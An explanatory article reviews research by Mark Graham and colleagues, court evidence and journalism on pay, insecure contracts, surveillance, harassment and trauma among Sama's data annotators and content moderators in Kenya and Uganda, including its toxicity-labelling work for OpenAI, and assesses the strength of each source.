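# Mark Graham on data annotators and content moderators in Kenya and Uganda

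## Who is Mark Graham, and how did he and his colleagues study this work?

Mark Graham is professor of internet geography at the Oxford Internet Institute and director of Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on how they treat their workers. The University of Oxford's profile *Professor Mark Graham* lists among his earlier books *The Digital Continent* (2022), about Africa's place in worldwide networks of digital work. Since 2023, he and several colleagues have written about people in Kenya and Uganda who prepare data for AI systems or check what users post on social media. Their main case is the company Sama.

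Graham wrote most of this research with others. James Muldoon and Callum Cant, who wrote *Feeding the Machine* (2024) with him, are management professors at the University of Essex. Publishers Weekly's review of the book credits them with the earlier books *Platform Socialism* and *Riding for Deliveroo*. Funda Ustek Spilda and Lola Brittain, both then at the Oxford Internet Institute, worked with Cant and Graham on the first Fairwork report about Sama.

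Graham (2024), in *The Hidden Human Cost of AI*, an interview with his own institute, said that he started Fairwork because of the gap between how technology companies present themselves and what their workers experience. By the time of the interview, the project had scored almost 700 companies in 38 countries. The researchers score each company out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and hope that it will change its practices to earn a better score. They call this action research, meaning that they try to change the workplaces they study as well as describe them.

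### Annotation, moderation and outsourcing

Graham and his co-authors use the term "data work" for the human tasks on which AI systems and online platforms depend. One is data annotation, the labelling of images, video or text so that a machine learning system can learn from them. An annotator might mark every traffic light in photographs of streets so that a driverless car's software can learn to tell a traffic light from a street sign. Another is content moderation, which means reviewing posts on a platform and removing those that break its rules. A Facebook moderator watches a video and decides whether it can stay up.

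Technology companies mostly buy this work from outsourcing firms, called business process outsourcing companies or BPOs. In an interview with NU-Q Views' *Behind the Screen*, published by Northwestern University in Qatar, Graham gave the example of a client that asks for ten million images to be labelled in a certain way by a certain date, without telling the firm what product they are for. The outsourcing firm finds and trains the staff, sets their targets and answers to the client for speed and accuracy.

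Its workers are employees, unlike people on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025) explains that people on those sites are paid for each tiny task and have no labour contract. Earlier research on low pay and insecurity in data work concentrated on such sites. According to Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, the work has been shifting towards outsourcing firms because the tasks have become more complex and clients want more accurate labels. But Graham told NU-Q Views that nondisclosure agreements bind companies all along the supply chain, and that the average firm in the sector hesitates to give researchers the access they need.

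Some of these firms practise impact sourcing, which means deliberately hiring poor or disadvantaged people for outsourced work to reduce poverty. A firm might hire an unemployed person from an informal settlement and train them to transcribe audio files. The Rockefeller Foundation promoted the idea from the late 2000s, when outsourcing companies were looking for a social purpose and development agencies wanted to create jobs. Impact sourcing also had to be commercially viable. Muldoon and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy Accenture in which clients ranked cost and quality above any social objective.

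### Sama

Leila Janah founded Sama in 2008 and helped the Rockefeller Foundation develop the theory of impact sourcing. She had first planned a for-profit marketplace for outsourced work, then settled on a non-profit, Samasource, named after a Sanskrit word for "equal" or "fair". She argued that a secure job at a living wage would do more for poor people than an expensive aid programme. Sama was still a non-profit in 2017, when one of the people who wrote *The poverty of ethical AI* first did research there. It later became a for-profit company and raised $14.8 million and then $70 million from investors. Janah died in 2020.

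Muldoon and colleagues think the investors' need for returns will very likely conflict with the company's social aims. But they also report that the backers of the larger funding round included a development fund and a pension fund. Senior managers at Sama indicated that both would accept lower margins and wait longer for returns than ordinary venture investors.

The company is headquartered in San Francisco and does the most labour-intensive part of its business in East Africa. Its main product is training data for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. It markets itself as an "ethical AI" company, holds B Corp certification (a private label for businesses that meet social and environmental standards) and claims to have worked with a quarter of the Fortune 500, including Google, Walmart and Microsoft. In 2023 it employed between 2,000 and 4,000 people at any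 one time at four centres in Nairobi, Kampala and Gulu. Fairwork (2025), in its follow-up report, puts the workforce at more than 3,000 in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda, where the Kampala centre has since closed.

Sama selects its entry-level staff by previous earnings, work history, education and neighbourhood. It reports that 70 percent of the people it hired in Nairobi under this scheme had lived on less than $1.90 a day, and 76 percent had been unemployed or underemployed. In Gulu, in northern Uganda, almost everyone the researchers interviewed had a bachelor's degree. Managers there said they preferred graduates because they learned the work faster, and one supervisor said the centre now hired only graduates at entry level. Hiring in Gulu had moved well away from Janah's aim of reaching "the poorest of the poor".

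### The 2023 fieldwork

The study came out of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an initiative supported by 29 countries. GPAI had funded a team at the Oxford Internet Institute to turn general principles for AI into workplace standards. The team consulted governments, companies, unions and experts, published a first version in 2022, and then wanted to test it in real workplaces. Senior managers at Sama who took part in GPAI volunteered their company. The other case was Amazon's British operations.

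Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023), in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*, describe two weeks of fieldwork in April and May 2023. The team visited two centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, but not Kampala. They watched people work on the production floors, attended management presentations, read internal documents and visited the neighbourhoods and villages where employees lived. They also conducted 46 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can follow up on whatever the other person raises. The interviews lasted 45 to 75 minutes and covered daily tasks, targets, discipline, expectations of management and how people felt about the job. The researchers recorded and transcribed them, removed identifying details and sorted the transcripts by theme.

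Sama invited current employees on the researchers' behalf and lent its meeting rooms. The researchers had asked for men and women, various roles, and both day and night shifts. Some of these employees said that management had invited them personally. Without Sama's knowledge, the team also found current and former workers by snowball sampling, in which each contact suggests others. These included people waiting for a new contract, moderators Sama had laid off from its work for Meta (the owner of Facebook), and people whose contracts had lapsed during attempts to form a union.

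Sama closed its content moderation business in March 2023, the month before the visits began. The researchers therefore observed annotation on the production floors, but their evidence about moderation comes from the recollections of former moderators.

Of the 46 interviewees, 26 were men and 20 were women. Nineteen were Kenyan, 17 were Ugandan and 10 were of other nationalities. Three quarters were between 26 and 35 years old, and 30 had at least a bachelor's degree. The total includes team leaders and senior managers as well as junior staff, and neither the report nor the article gives the number of ordinary annotators or the number of people in each recruitment group. In the report, Cant and colleagues count 46 interviews in all, while in the article, Muldoon and colleagues give 46 as the number of interviews at Sama's centres and describe the outside sample as an addition. The report's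 count is probably right, since the article's table of participants also totals 46.

### What the interviews can and cannot establish

This design works well for finding out how work is organised and whether a company follows its own policies, because the team could compare managers' accounts with workers' accounts and check both against documents. Senior managers, for example, said that most employees "might be on a yearly contract", but most of the workers the team asked had contracts of one or three months. The researchers also checked what people told them about pay against payslips. A few consistent, detailed accounts backed by documents are enough to show that a practice exists and how it works.

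The interviews are not enough to show how common the practice is. Cant and colleagues state that they did not aim for a representative sample, and 46 people, some of them managers, could hardly represent a workforce of 2,000 to 4,000. When *The poverty of ethical AI* reports what "most workers we spoke to" had experienced, this refers to a majority of an unstated number of people, not a majority of Sama's staff.

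The two ways of finding interviewees probably bias the results in opposite directions. Workers interviewed in the employer's meeting room at a manager's invitation had reason to be careful. The researchers' visits may also have improved managers' behaviour. One worker in the production area said managers weren't shouting as they usually did because the researchers were there. People who had lost their jobs in a mass redundancy or a union dispute had more cause for grievance than the average employee, and snowball sampling tends to lead from one such person to the next. A complaint that came up in both groups would be much stronger evidence than one confined to either, but the authors rarely indicate which group a quotation comes from, so readers can't check this.

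The team did not study other outsourcing firms systematically, which limits what the case can show about the industry. Interviewees who had worked elsewhere in the region thought Sama was one of the better employers, so Muldoon and colleagues infer that conditions at comparable firms are similar or worse. This inference is plausible, but it rests on anecdote and a few studies by others.

GPAI paid for the research. Sama contributed no money, had no part in the design or analysis and could not veto the findings, and the researchers declared no conflict of interest. Sama still had fairly close ties to the project. The report's acknowledgements list Alex Shee both as a GPAI expert and as Sama's lead collaborator. Fairwork's procedure also lets a company see its provisional score and send in more evidence before publication, which gives it a chance to correct errors but also to negotiate. Two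 external reviewers scored the evidence separately as a check on the team's judgement. The team also revised its scoring principles in light of what they learned at Sama and Amazon.

### How the report, the article and the book fit together

The Fairwork report and the journal article both appeared in December 2023 and draw on the same fieldwork, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Both quote a worker saying "next week I don't have a contract." He is an anonymous participant in the article, but the report gives him the pseudonym Mukisa and says he is 27 and has been with the company for nearly five years.

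The report and the article still read very differently. The team showed Sama their first findings in August 2023, and in response the company made or promised 24 changes. The report concentrates on those changes and calls Sama's collaboration "exemplary". The article, which the team had submitted to the journal in July, describes the workplace as they found it and discusses the changes only in its conclusion. Its abstract describes "alarming accounts" of low wages and insecure work. Reading only one of them gives a lopsided picture. Fairwork's 2025 report is a separate source because it is based on a new round of interviews.

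*Feeding the Machine* grew out of the same visit. Graham told NU-Q Views that Fairwork had tried its method on one company in Kenya that marketed its services as ethical AI, and that workers there were in tears. He said he and two colleagues then decided an academic report would not be enough. He did not name the company, but the description fits Sama and no other firm in the published research. Beyond the 2023 fieldwork, the book draws on hundreds of interviews over more than a decade. Its chapters also cover an engineer in London, a technician at a data centre in Iceland and an Irish voice artist.

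Two of the book's central figures are Mercy, a content moderator in Kenya, and Anita, an annotator in Uganda. According to *AI Ethics Feeding the Machine*, a summary of the book by the University of Texas project Ethics Unwrapped, both work for an outsourcing company, which the summary does not name. The company is probably Sama, which moderated content for Meta in Nairobi, as Mercy's employer did, and annotates data in Uganda. Because this is an inference from matching details, the book's account of Mercy and Anita is evidence about Sama only where the article or the Fairwork reports, which name the company, describe the same practice.

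## What did annotators report about pay, contracts and surveillance?

*Feeding the Machine*, in an edited extract published by the Guardian (2024), describes Anita, who was labelling video for an autonomous vehicle company when the researchers spoke to her in Gulu, the largest city in northern Uganda. She watched footage of drivers for hours and marked any sign that they were losing concentration or falling asleep. The manufacturer needed her labels to build a system that monitors the driver's face and eyes from inside the car. The work was so monotonous that her own eyes kept closing. Some of her former colleagues now sold vegetables or popcorn by the road, and she mainly worried about hitting her targets and avoiding being laid off herself.

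The extract also quotes a worker saying "you are like a walking zombie". The same words appear in the journal article, so Anita's unnamed employer is almost certainly Sama.

### What $1.16 an hour means

According to the book, an annotator in Gulu like Anita can typically expect to earn about 800,000 Ugandan shillings a month for 45 hours a week, or a little over $200 a month (about $1.16 an hour). The extract doesn't give Anita's own pay.

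The book's figure of $1.16 an hour is a little too high. It seems to be based on a month of exactly four weeks, or 180 hours at 45 hours a week, for which the pay is $209. A calendar month averages 4.33 weeks, or 195 hours, so $209 comes to $1.07 an hour. Muldoon and colleagues use a slightly different exchange rate in the article and convert 800,000 shillings to $215.20, which gives $1.10 an hour.

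One unpaid five-hour shift every Saturday would lower the hourly rate on a monthly salary of 800,000 shillings to just below $1. The lowest-paid Ugandan staff told the researchers that their base salaries ranged from 620,000 to 800,000 shillings. Over a full month, 620,000 shillings is about $0.86 an hour.

### Base pay and Sama's own living wage

A living wage is pay for a standard working week that covers a decent life for a worker and their family, including food, housing, schooling, health care and emergencies. Sama's impact team calculates one every year using the Anker method, which estimates the cost of these needs separately for each place. Sama said publicly that it paid everyone at least this much. The table compares Sama's 2022 living wage figures with the monthly base pay that Muldoon and colleagues recorded in spring 2023.

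| Evidence | Base pay | Sama's 2022 living wage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, payslip | 23,805 KES | 27,469 KES | 13% below |
| Kenya, a worker's report of starting pay | 20,000 KES | 27,469 KES | 27% below |
| Kenya, a worker's report | 28,000 KES | 27,469 KES | 2% above |
| Uganda, lowest report | 620,000 UGX | 819,495 UGX (Gulu) | 24% below |
| Uganda, highest report | 800,000 UGX | 819,495 UGX (Gulu) | 2% below |

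Two more Ugandan workers reported 740,000 and 751,000 shillings, which are 8 to 10 percent below the Gulu figure. The real gap is probably larger, because the pay is from 2023 and the Gulu figure is based on 2022 prices. Sama's estimate of the Kenyan living wage rose by 14.3 percent in 2022.

These are only a handful of salaries, and I'd trust the payslip more than the lowest reports. In September 2023 Sama raised all base pay to the living wage, and Cant and colleagues put the largest rise at 15 percent. A rise of that size would bring the pay on the payslip almost exactly to the living wage, but someone on 20,000 Kenyan shillings would have needed 37 percent. Perhaps the workers who gave the lowest figures meant their pay after deductions, or an older starting rate. Either way, managers didn't dispute that some people earned less than the living wage.

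Sama staff gave several explanations for paying less than the living wage. A member of the impact team said they passed the figure on to executives and payroll, and "that's kind of where I leave it off". A senior employee said Sama was a business and liked to use the "flexibility" in the numbers to pay a little less. A senior manager called the living wage a benchmark, blamed high inflation for the shortfall, and said everyone reached the benchmark once benefits, average bonuses and performance incentives were included. That may be true on average, but workers can't count on a bonus that depends on hitting targets to pay the rent, and Sama's marketing described the living wage as a minimum.

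Some workers borrowed to get by. One had borrowed 300,000 Ugandan shillings the previous month and said that their whole salary for the current month would go on loan repayments.

### The evidence that Sama's jobs made people better off

One senior manager estimated that Sama paid 10 to 15 percent more than other outsourcing firms in the region, and another said the goal for entry-level jobs was 20 percent. Managers have an interest in saying so, and the article has no outside wage data to check their claims against, but favourable comparisons from workers who had been at other firms are consistent with them. Some workers said the job had let them pay off debts, study or support parents and siblings.

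Much better evidence comes from a randomised trial in Nairobi. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's free ten-day course in digital skills. They split the applicants into three groups. The first, of 286 people, took the course but could not apply for jobs at Sama. The second, of 548, took the course and were referred to Sama, where they still had to pass the usual interviews. The other 281 got neither, as a control group. The first survey began in April 2017, according to *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials. The researchers followed up by phone about 16 months and two and a half years later.

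At the last survey, the control group earned an average of 13,440 Kenyan shillings a month. People with the course and a referral earned 4,973 shillings more, a gain of 37 percent overall, 60 percent for women and 26 percent for men. Their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower, and they had more savings and rated their lives about half a point higher on a ten-point scale.

Muldoon and colleagues cite this as a 40 percent gain for people who received "training and a job with Sama". But the trial's 37 percent figure is an average over everyone in the referral group, and only about half of them ever worked at Sama. The gain for those who did was probably larger.

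The result is less impressive as evidence about wages because the referral group worked 22 percent more hours than the control group, so its average earnings per hour were only about 12 percent higher. Much of the benefit came from having work at all. The effect of the referral is also harder to separate from the effect of the course. After two and a half years, people who had only taken the course earned about 2,000 shillings more than the control group, a difference small enough to be chance. The referral group earned 2,940 shillings more than the course-only group, and a gap that large would occur about 8 percent of the time if the referral made no difference to earnings.

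Still, I think the trial shows convincingly that access to these jobs helped people. This is consistent with the finding on the living wage. The trial compared people's earnings with what they would probably have earned otherwise, which in Nairobi often meant casual work or none, whereas a living wage is based on what a family needs. The Kenyan worker with the payslip earned 77 percent more than the control group had averaged about three years earlier (before adjusting for inflation), but 13 percent less than Sama thought a family needed.

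The trial also provides little evidence about working conditions in 2023. Atkin and colleagues partnered with Sama, finished their surveys in 2020 and did not study contracts or surveillance. They put average pay at $301 a month and called it generous, but that figure includes benefits, so it can't be compared directly with the base pay in the table.

### Short contracts and the bench

Short contracts usually lasted one or three months, though some lasted only a week. When a contract ended and Sama had no project for a worker, they waited without pay on "the bench" until the company called them back, which could take months. One worker described colleagues crying as they left for the bench.

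The arrangement suited a business whose clients start and stop large projects at short notice. Senior managers said that at any one time there could be around 40,000 applicants, another 2,000 people who had finished the training course, and 1,000 on the bench, trained and waiting to come back. The workforce was then 2,000 to 4,000, so there were at least ten applicants for every job.

Short contracts also made it easy for managers to punish workers who missed targets or complained, since they could let the contract run out instead of dismissing them. Cant and colleagues report that workers who had fallen behind rushed to catch up before their renewal date because they expected to be among the first to be dropped.

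Sama's top managers told the researchers that they had not known how widespread one-month contracts were, and that the practice had spread without their input. That may be true of those managers, but at least some senior staff knew. One senior employee described being surprised to discover the contract system after joining, since Sama advertised full-time employment and "we are essentially just contracting people".

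### Targets, monitoring and unpaid hours

Annotators arrived at 7:40 a.m., often after a one- or two-hour journey, and worked from 8:00 to 6:00 with an hour of breaks. They were supposed to fit toilet visits into that hour. Biometric scanners controlled the entrance and CCTV cameras covered the building.

Software on each computer recorded workers as "productive" when they were working, "idle" when their hands were off the keyboard and "out of focus" when they had opened another website or browser. Other codes covered training, wellness sessions and bathroom breaks. Supervisors could also watch screens remotely with a program called TimeDoctor, which workers described as overbearing and invasive.

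The company judged people on attendance, time worked and accuracy, and each project had its own daily target. Abbo (a pseudonym), a 28-year-old annotator in Gulu, had been on one project since 2019. Her target had risen from 500 tasks a day to 800. She had worked seven days a week for more than a year because the client wanted it, and she described eye problems, back pain and blackouts. When she asked for time off, managers told her they couldn't put the project at risk for one person.

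Annotators who missed the daily target might have to stay an extra hour without pay. If they were still behind at the end of the week, a team leader could ask them to come in on Saturday for another five or six unpaid hours. Continued poor results led to a performance improvement plan, which could end with the worker leaving the company within six weeks. One person reported working 60 hours a week or more, above the Kenyan legal limit of 58. Sama was supposed to pay for some overtime, but Abbo had received no overtime pay for three months, and earlier payments had been lower than her normal rate.

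None of this depended on very sophisticated technology. The software showed managers who was behind, but people stayed late because they were afraid of the bench. Some skipped lunch to keep up. The evidence for this fear is fairly strong, because team leaders as well as aggrieved workers spoke in these terms. One team leader called workers who questioned targets "poison". The evidence that managers kept informers among the staff to report on union activity is much weaker, since the book presents this only as something some workers believed.

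Muldoon and colleagues place part of the responsibility on clients. Many managers thought clients would take their contracts elsewhere if they didn't manage workers this way. But some of the better conditions at Sama existed because a client had asked for them. Sama later promised longer contracts and an end to screen monitoring, though Fairwork still found gaps in job security in 2025.

### Pregnancy and sexual coercion

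The researchers heard of no difference in pay between men and women, and Sama promised three months of paid maternity leave. But interviewees said some managers put pregnant women on the bench shortly before their due date so the company could avoid paying for the leave. One worker said this had happened to friends of hers "like 5, 6 or 7 times". Cant and colleagues also heard that managers had ignored new mothers who asked to avoid night shifts or needed longer breaks to pump breast milk.

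Interviewees also described male managers who offered women jobs in exchange for sex. One said managers told applicants they would be hired only if they agreed to become the manager's girlfriend. Others said women already at the company saw a relationship with a manager as the only way to keep their jobs, and nobody complained because they feared being fired. One worker said most managers had girlfriends among the junior staff. A worker at a different centre also called the practice widespread.

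The article cites no complaint files or disciplinary records to support this testimony. The quoted speakers mostly describe what happened to other women, and they could not have known how many managers were involved. But the researchers held follow-up interviews specifically on harassment and heard similar accounts from more than one centre. Women who had experienced coercion also had good reasons not to talk about it. I take the testimony seriously as evidence that coercion occurred, but I don't think it is enough to estimate how often.

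The contract system helps explain the maternity accounts, because a manager who wanted to avoid paying for leave only had to wait for a one- or three-month contract to expire.

### Later evidence from other Kenyan data workers

Two surveys from June 2026 suggest that similar problems exist beyond the people Graham's team interviewed. *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, draws on a confidential survey sent through Telegram and WhatsApp groups and on direct contact with workers. AlgorithmWatch published individual accounts but not the number of respondents or any percentages, so its survey can't show how common these experiences are.

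Several of the people it quotes had moderated content for an unnamed American outsourcing firm in Nairobi. Like Sama's annotators, they describe months on the bench. They also say that software scored them on tasks per hour, accuracy and idle time, and that the scores affected their bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. One former worker, Vivian, said that even disagreeing with an automated quality check could count against her. At Sama in 2023, by contrast, Cant and colleagues found that a person could review every automated decision in the annotation software and that the automated quality checks did not affect workers' scores. The difference might come from the type of work, the firm or the passage of time.

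WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports preliminary results from a survey of only 57 Kenyan data workers. WageIndicator, which collects data on wages, ran the survey with the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group. In the previous month, women had earned an average of 21,850 shillings and men 26,107 from their main platform or outsourcing firm. These averages are not adjusted for hours, and both are below the living wage that Sama calculated for Kenya in 2022. Women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month, and six in ten respondents found the job mentally exhausting.

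Nine in ten respondents were worried about their future. But participation was voluntary and the survey ran during mass layoffs, so the figure is probably higher than it would be in a normal year. The sample also seems to mix employees of outsourcing firms with self-employed people who find tasks on online platforms. The self-employed workers often spent their unpaid hours looking for work.

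## What did content moderators say about psychological harm, and how does this connect to ChatGPT?

Mercy, the moderator in *Feeding the Machine*, checked Facebook posts for Meta at an outsourcing office in Nairobi. One day she opened a video of a fatal car crash that a user had flagged. As the camera moved closer, she recognised her grandfather among the victims. In the extract the Guardian published, she ran outside in tears and phoned relatives, who had not yet heard the news. Her supervisor comforted her and offered her the next day off, but said that since she was already at work, she might as well finish her shift. She spent the rest of it reviewing more videos and photographs of the same crash.

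*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a similar experience of an Ethiopian moderator at Sama, under the pseudonym Wabe. In January 2022 he opened a livestream of killings in Ethiopia's civil war and saw people he had grown up with. He asked for a five-minute break, and when his supervisor refused, he walked out anyway and cried outside for 20 minutes. Neither story comes with documents, but Hellerstein did her own interviews in Nairobi, and the similarity of the two accounts makes each more believable.

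### How the job worked

Each flagged post reached a moderator as a "ticket". Mercy's target was one ticket every 55 seconds over a ten-hour shift, and the book gives a range of 500 to 1,000 tickets a day. If her shift included an hour of breaks, as the annotators' shifts did, her target comes to about 590 tickets a day, and someone who handled 1,000 would have had about 32 seconds for each. Wabe remembered having 60 to 70 seconds per ticket. Odongo (2026) reports from court records in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* that the limit was at first 70 seconds and later 50.

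Meta ranked its rules by seriousness, and moderators had to tag the worst violation in each post. Incitement to violence ranked above bullying, for example, so a moderator who heard an insult in the first few seconds of a video had to keep watching in case something worse followed. This made it hard to look away, and a long video could use up the time for several tickets.

### What former moderators told the researchers

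The moderators who described this job to Graham's team were all recalling past work, because Sama had already stopped moderating content. This is unclear from the extract, which mentions "dozens of workers just like Mercy" and visits to "content moderation centres". The team's 46 interviews also included annotators and managers.

Odongo's article could cause a similar confusion, since it says that Sama laid off more than 1,000 content moderators in April 2026. Sama told the Guardian, for a former moderator's article titled *I was a content moderator for Facebook*, that it had employed no moderators since March 2023. The employees it laid off were therefore probably annotators.

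The former moderators in the book describe seeing suicides, torture and rape "almost every day". One who had lost the job said most of them were psychologically damaged, and that some had attempted suicide and some of their marriages had ended. Others remembered collapsing in the office, becoming severely depressed and being hospitalised. One woman said members of a "liberation front" in a neighbouring country had posted moderators' names and photographs online with threats because they disagreed with moderation decisions. The company said it would look into better security at its buildings and told the workers to stay safe.

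When moderators were crying and shaking after watching beheading videos, managers told them they could take 30 minutes at some point that week to see a "wellness counsellor". According to the book, this was a colleague with no formal training as a psychologist. Moderators who ran from their desks without first entering the code for "idle" or "bathroom break" broke company policy, and their productivity scores could fall.

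The account of the codes is easy to believe because Muldoon and colleagues describe the same ones in the software that monitored annotators. Sama disagrees about the counsellors. It told the researchers that its well-being coaches had accreditation in counselling, which could be true of someone who had never trained as a psychologist. The reports of suicide attempts are harder to assess because they are about colleagues, and the book doesn't say how many people were involved. In 2025, Fairwork wrote more cautiously that workers "have alleged" mental health harm.

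### The PTSD diagnoses

Much more systematic evidence reached a Nairobi court in December 2024. Stockwell (2024) reported in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had assessed 144 volunteers, all former Facebook moderators. They had worked for Sama between 2019 and 2023 and were among 185 people suing Meta and Sama.

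Kanyanya classed 81 percent of the claimants he assessed, about 117 people, as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). More than 140 had a diagnosis of some kind, including depression and anxiety disorders, and some accounts wrongly give that figure as the number with severe PTSD. Even if none of the 41 claimants he did not assess had severe PTSD, 63 percent of all the claimants would have had it. The rate among all Sama's moderators could be lower, because people who were ill had more reason to join the lawsuit.

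Kanyanya concluded that moderating Facebook was the main cause. The symptoms support his conclusion to some extent, because many relate to things the moderators had seen at work, and poverty or unemployment would hardly explain such symptoms. The moderators had flashbacks and nightmares about particular tickets, and Odongo reports that four developed a fear of clustered holes after seeing holes in decomposing bodies.

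But the diagnoses can't show how much of the illness came from the job. According to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya examined the moderators about a year after they had stopped moderating, and his affidavit supported claims for 50 million Kenyan shillings each for mental distress. He had no assessments from before they joined Sama, and the press reports mention no comparison group. Some moderators may already have had trauma when they joined. Wabe, one of the claimants, had survived torture and prison in Ethiopia. All of them had lost their jobs, and many were migrants with uncertain permits. Foxglove, the British non-profit supporting the lawsuit, calls the harm "lifelong", but an assessment after one year can't establish that.

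Meta would not comment on the medical reports because of the lawsuit. It said its contracts set out what it expects on counselling, training and pay, and that moderators can blur graphic content or view it in black and white.

### Evidence on causes from a wider survey

In *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the content from those of working conditions. They surveyed 134 African moderators, mostly for TikTok and Meta, and interviewed 15 of them. The survey included CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress in the past week, on which a score above 20 indicates moderate-to-severe distress or worse. The moderators averaged 21.9, compared with 10.7 in a separate survey of 160 moderators in other parts of the world and a usual average of 9.9 in the general population.

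Of the 49 former Meta moderators, 78 percent were in the moderate-to-severe or severe range. They had worked for Sama or for Majorel, the firm that took over the Meta contract. Among TikTok moderators, 47 percent of former staff and 32 percent of current staff were in that range. Abdelkadir and colleagues give 47 percent as the figure for TikTok moderators in general, but their breakdown by employment status shows it applies only to former staff.

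Moderators who saw distressing content more often tended to report more distress. The survey measured frequency on a seven-step scale, and each step up was associated with an expected CORE-10 score 0.9 points higher, after adjustment for other factors. Among former moderators, those with another job scored about 4.1 points lower than those without one. Both the content and life after the job therefore seem to matter, though severe distress can also stop someone from finding work. A single survey can't show whether people got worse after leaving or the worst affected were more likely to leave.

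The researchers recruited respondents through moderators' online groups, including union groups, and acknowledge that this may have skewed the sample. Some respondents may also be claimants in the lawsuit, so the survey and the diagnoses might partly cover the same people. Sama recruited one of the researchers, Fasica Gebrekidan, to moderate Facebook in March 2021. Her earlier account, *Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024), attributes mental illness and drug dependency among African data workers to the job. Her experience probably helped the team ask better questions, but it also means that these sources are not fully independent.

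The interviews suggest that the complaints about counselling at Sama were not unusual. Moderators at several firms said that counsellors passed what they heard on to managers. One moderator calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day, while more than 200 were on shift. A former TikTok moderator said that a tool that greyed out part of an image was little help because she had to see the picture clearly to find the violation, and missing one lowered her accuracy score.

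### Sama's work for OpenAI

The link to ChatGPT comes from a different project at Sama. In a TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) found that OpenAI had hired Sama in late 2021 to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers on the project.

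OpenAI wanted the labels for a toxicity filter. GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, had learned from hundreds of billions of words taken from the internet and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. Because even hundreds of people could not read that much text in a reasonable time, people can instead read a much smaller sample and put each passage into a category. A second model then learns which patterns of words tend to appear in each category and estimates how likely a new passage is to belong there. If the estimate is high enough, the system can block the passage before a user sees it, or remove it from the data used to train a later model. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's work contributed to both uses.

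People who understand the text have to label the examples, and some were hard to label. One story opened with a rape but later suggested that the victim had consented. The worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence, and the documents Perrigo saw contain no reply.

Sama disputed several of the workers' claims:

| Subject | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's reply |
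|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could only attend group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker reading 250 a shift would have had just over two minutes for each, while one reading 70 would have had nearly eight. Sama would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74, so we can learn little from its figures about the pay of junior staff, who made up most of the teams. Perrigo reported that these workers received a base salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of about $70 for explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy.

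OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, but it did not publish a breakdown.

All four of Perrigo's interviewees said the work had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse he had read. Two former workers later spoke under their own names to TheWrap, an entertainment and media news site. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst, described insomnia, depression and panic attacks, and said that making ChatGPT safe "destroyed my family". His team leader, Richard Mathenge, said the counsellor had asked basic questions and was clearly unqualified. Both men also took pride in the work. They may have been among Perrigo's anonymous sources, so the two articles may quote fewer than six people.

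Mathenge put the pay at about $1 an hour and sometimes less, which is below Perrigo's figure. He may have left out the bonuses, since the base salary alone comes to about $0.87 an hour for a 45-hour week.

OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It had understood that workers could have one-to-one counselling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure to explicit content was limited. If the workers' accounts are right, OpenAI either didn't check these protections or didn't check them well enough. The labour rights group Equidem later put its own findings about traumatic moderation and labelling to several companies. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI replied that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims.

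### Why the contract ended early

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began, and that Sama then cancelled all its OpenAI projects. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

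Managers gave the four workers a different explanation for the end of the OpenAI work. They blamed bad publicity from TIME's investigation into Sama's moderation for Facebook, published on 14 February. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The timing fits the managers' explanation well, but the illegal images would have been reason enough on their own, and both may have contributed.

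Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months early. OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000, instead of the planned $200,000. Most workers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. When managers told them that Sama no longer wanted to expose its staff to such material, the workers replied that the project was how they supported their families.

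### What Graham's team can and cannot say about ChatGPT

The labelling for OpenAI had ended more than a year before Graham's team arrived. Muldoon and colleagues cite Perrigo's reporting as background, but the annotators they met, like Anita, worked mainly on images and video. Their accounts describe what annotation at Sama was like but don't show how OpenAI built ChatGPT.

The work for OpenAI also differed from Mercy's job. Okinyi's team labelled text to train a model, which is data annotation, though both jobs involved disturbing material and people often call both content moderation.

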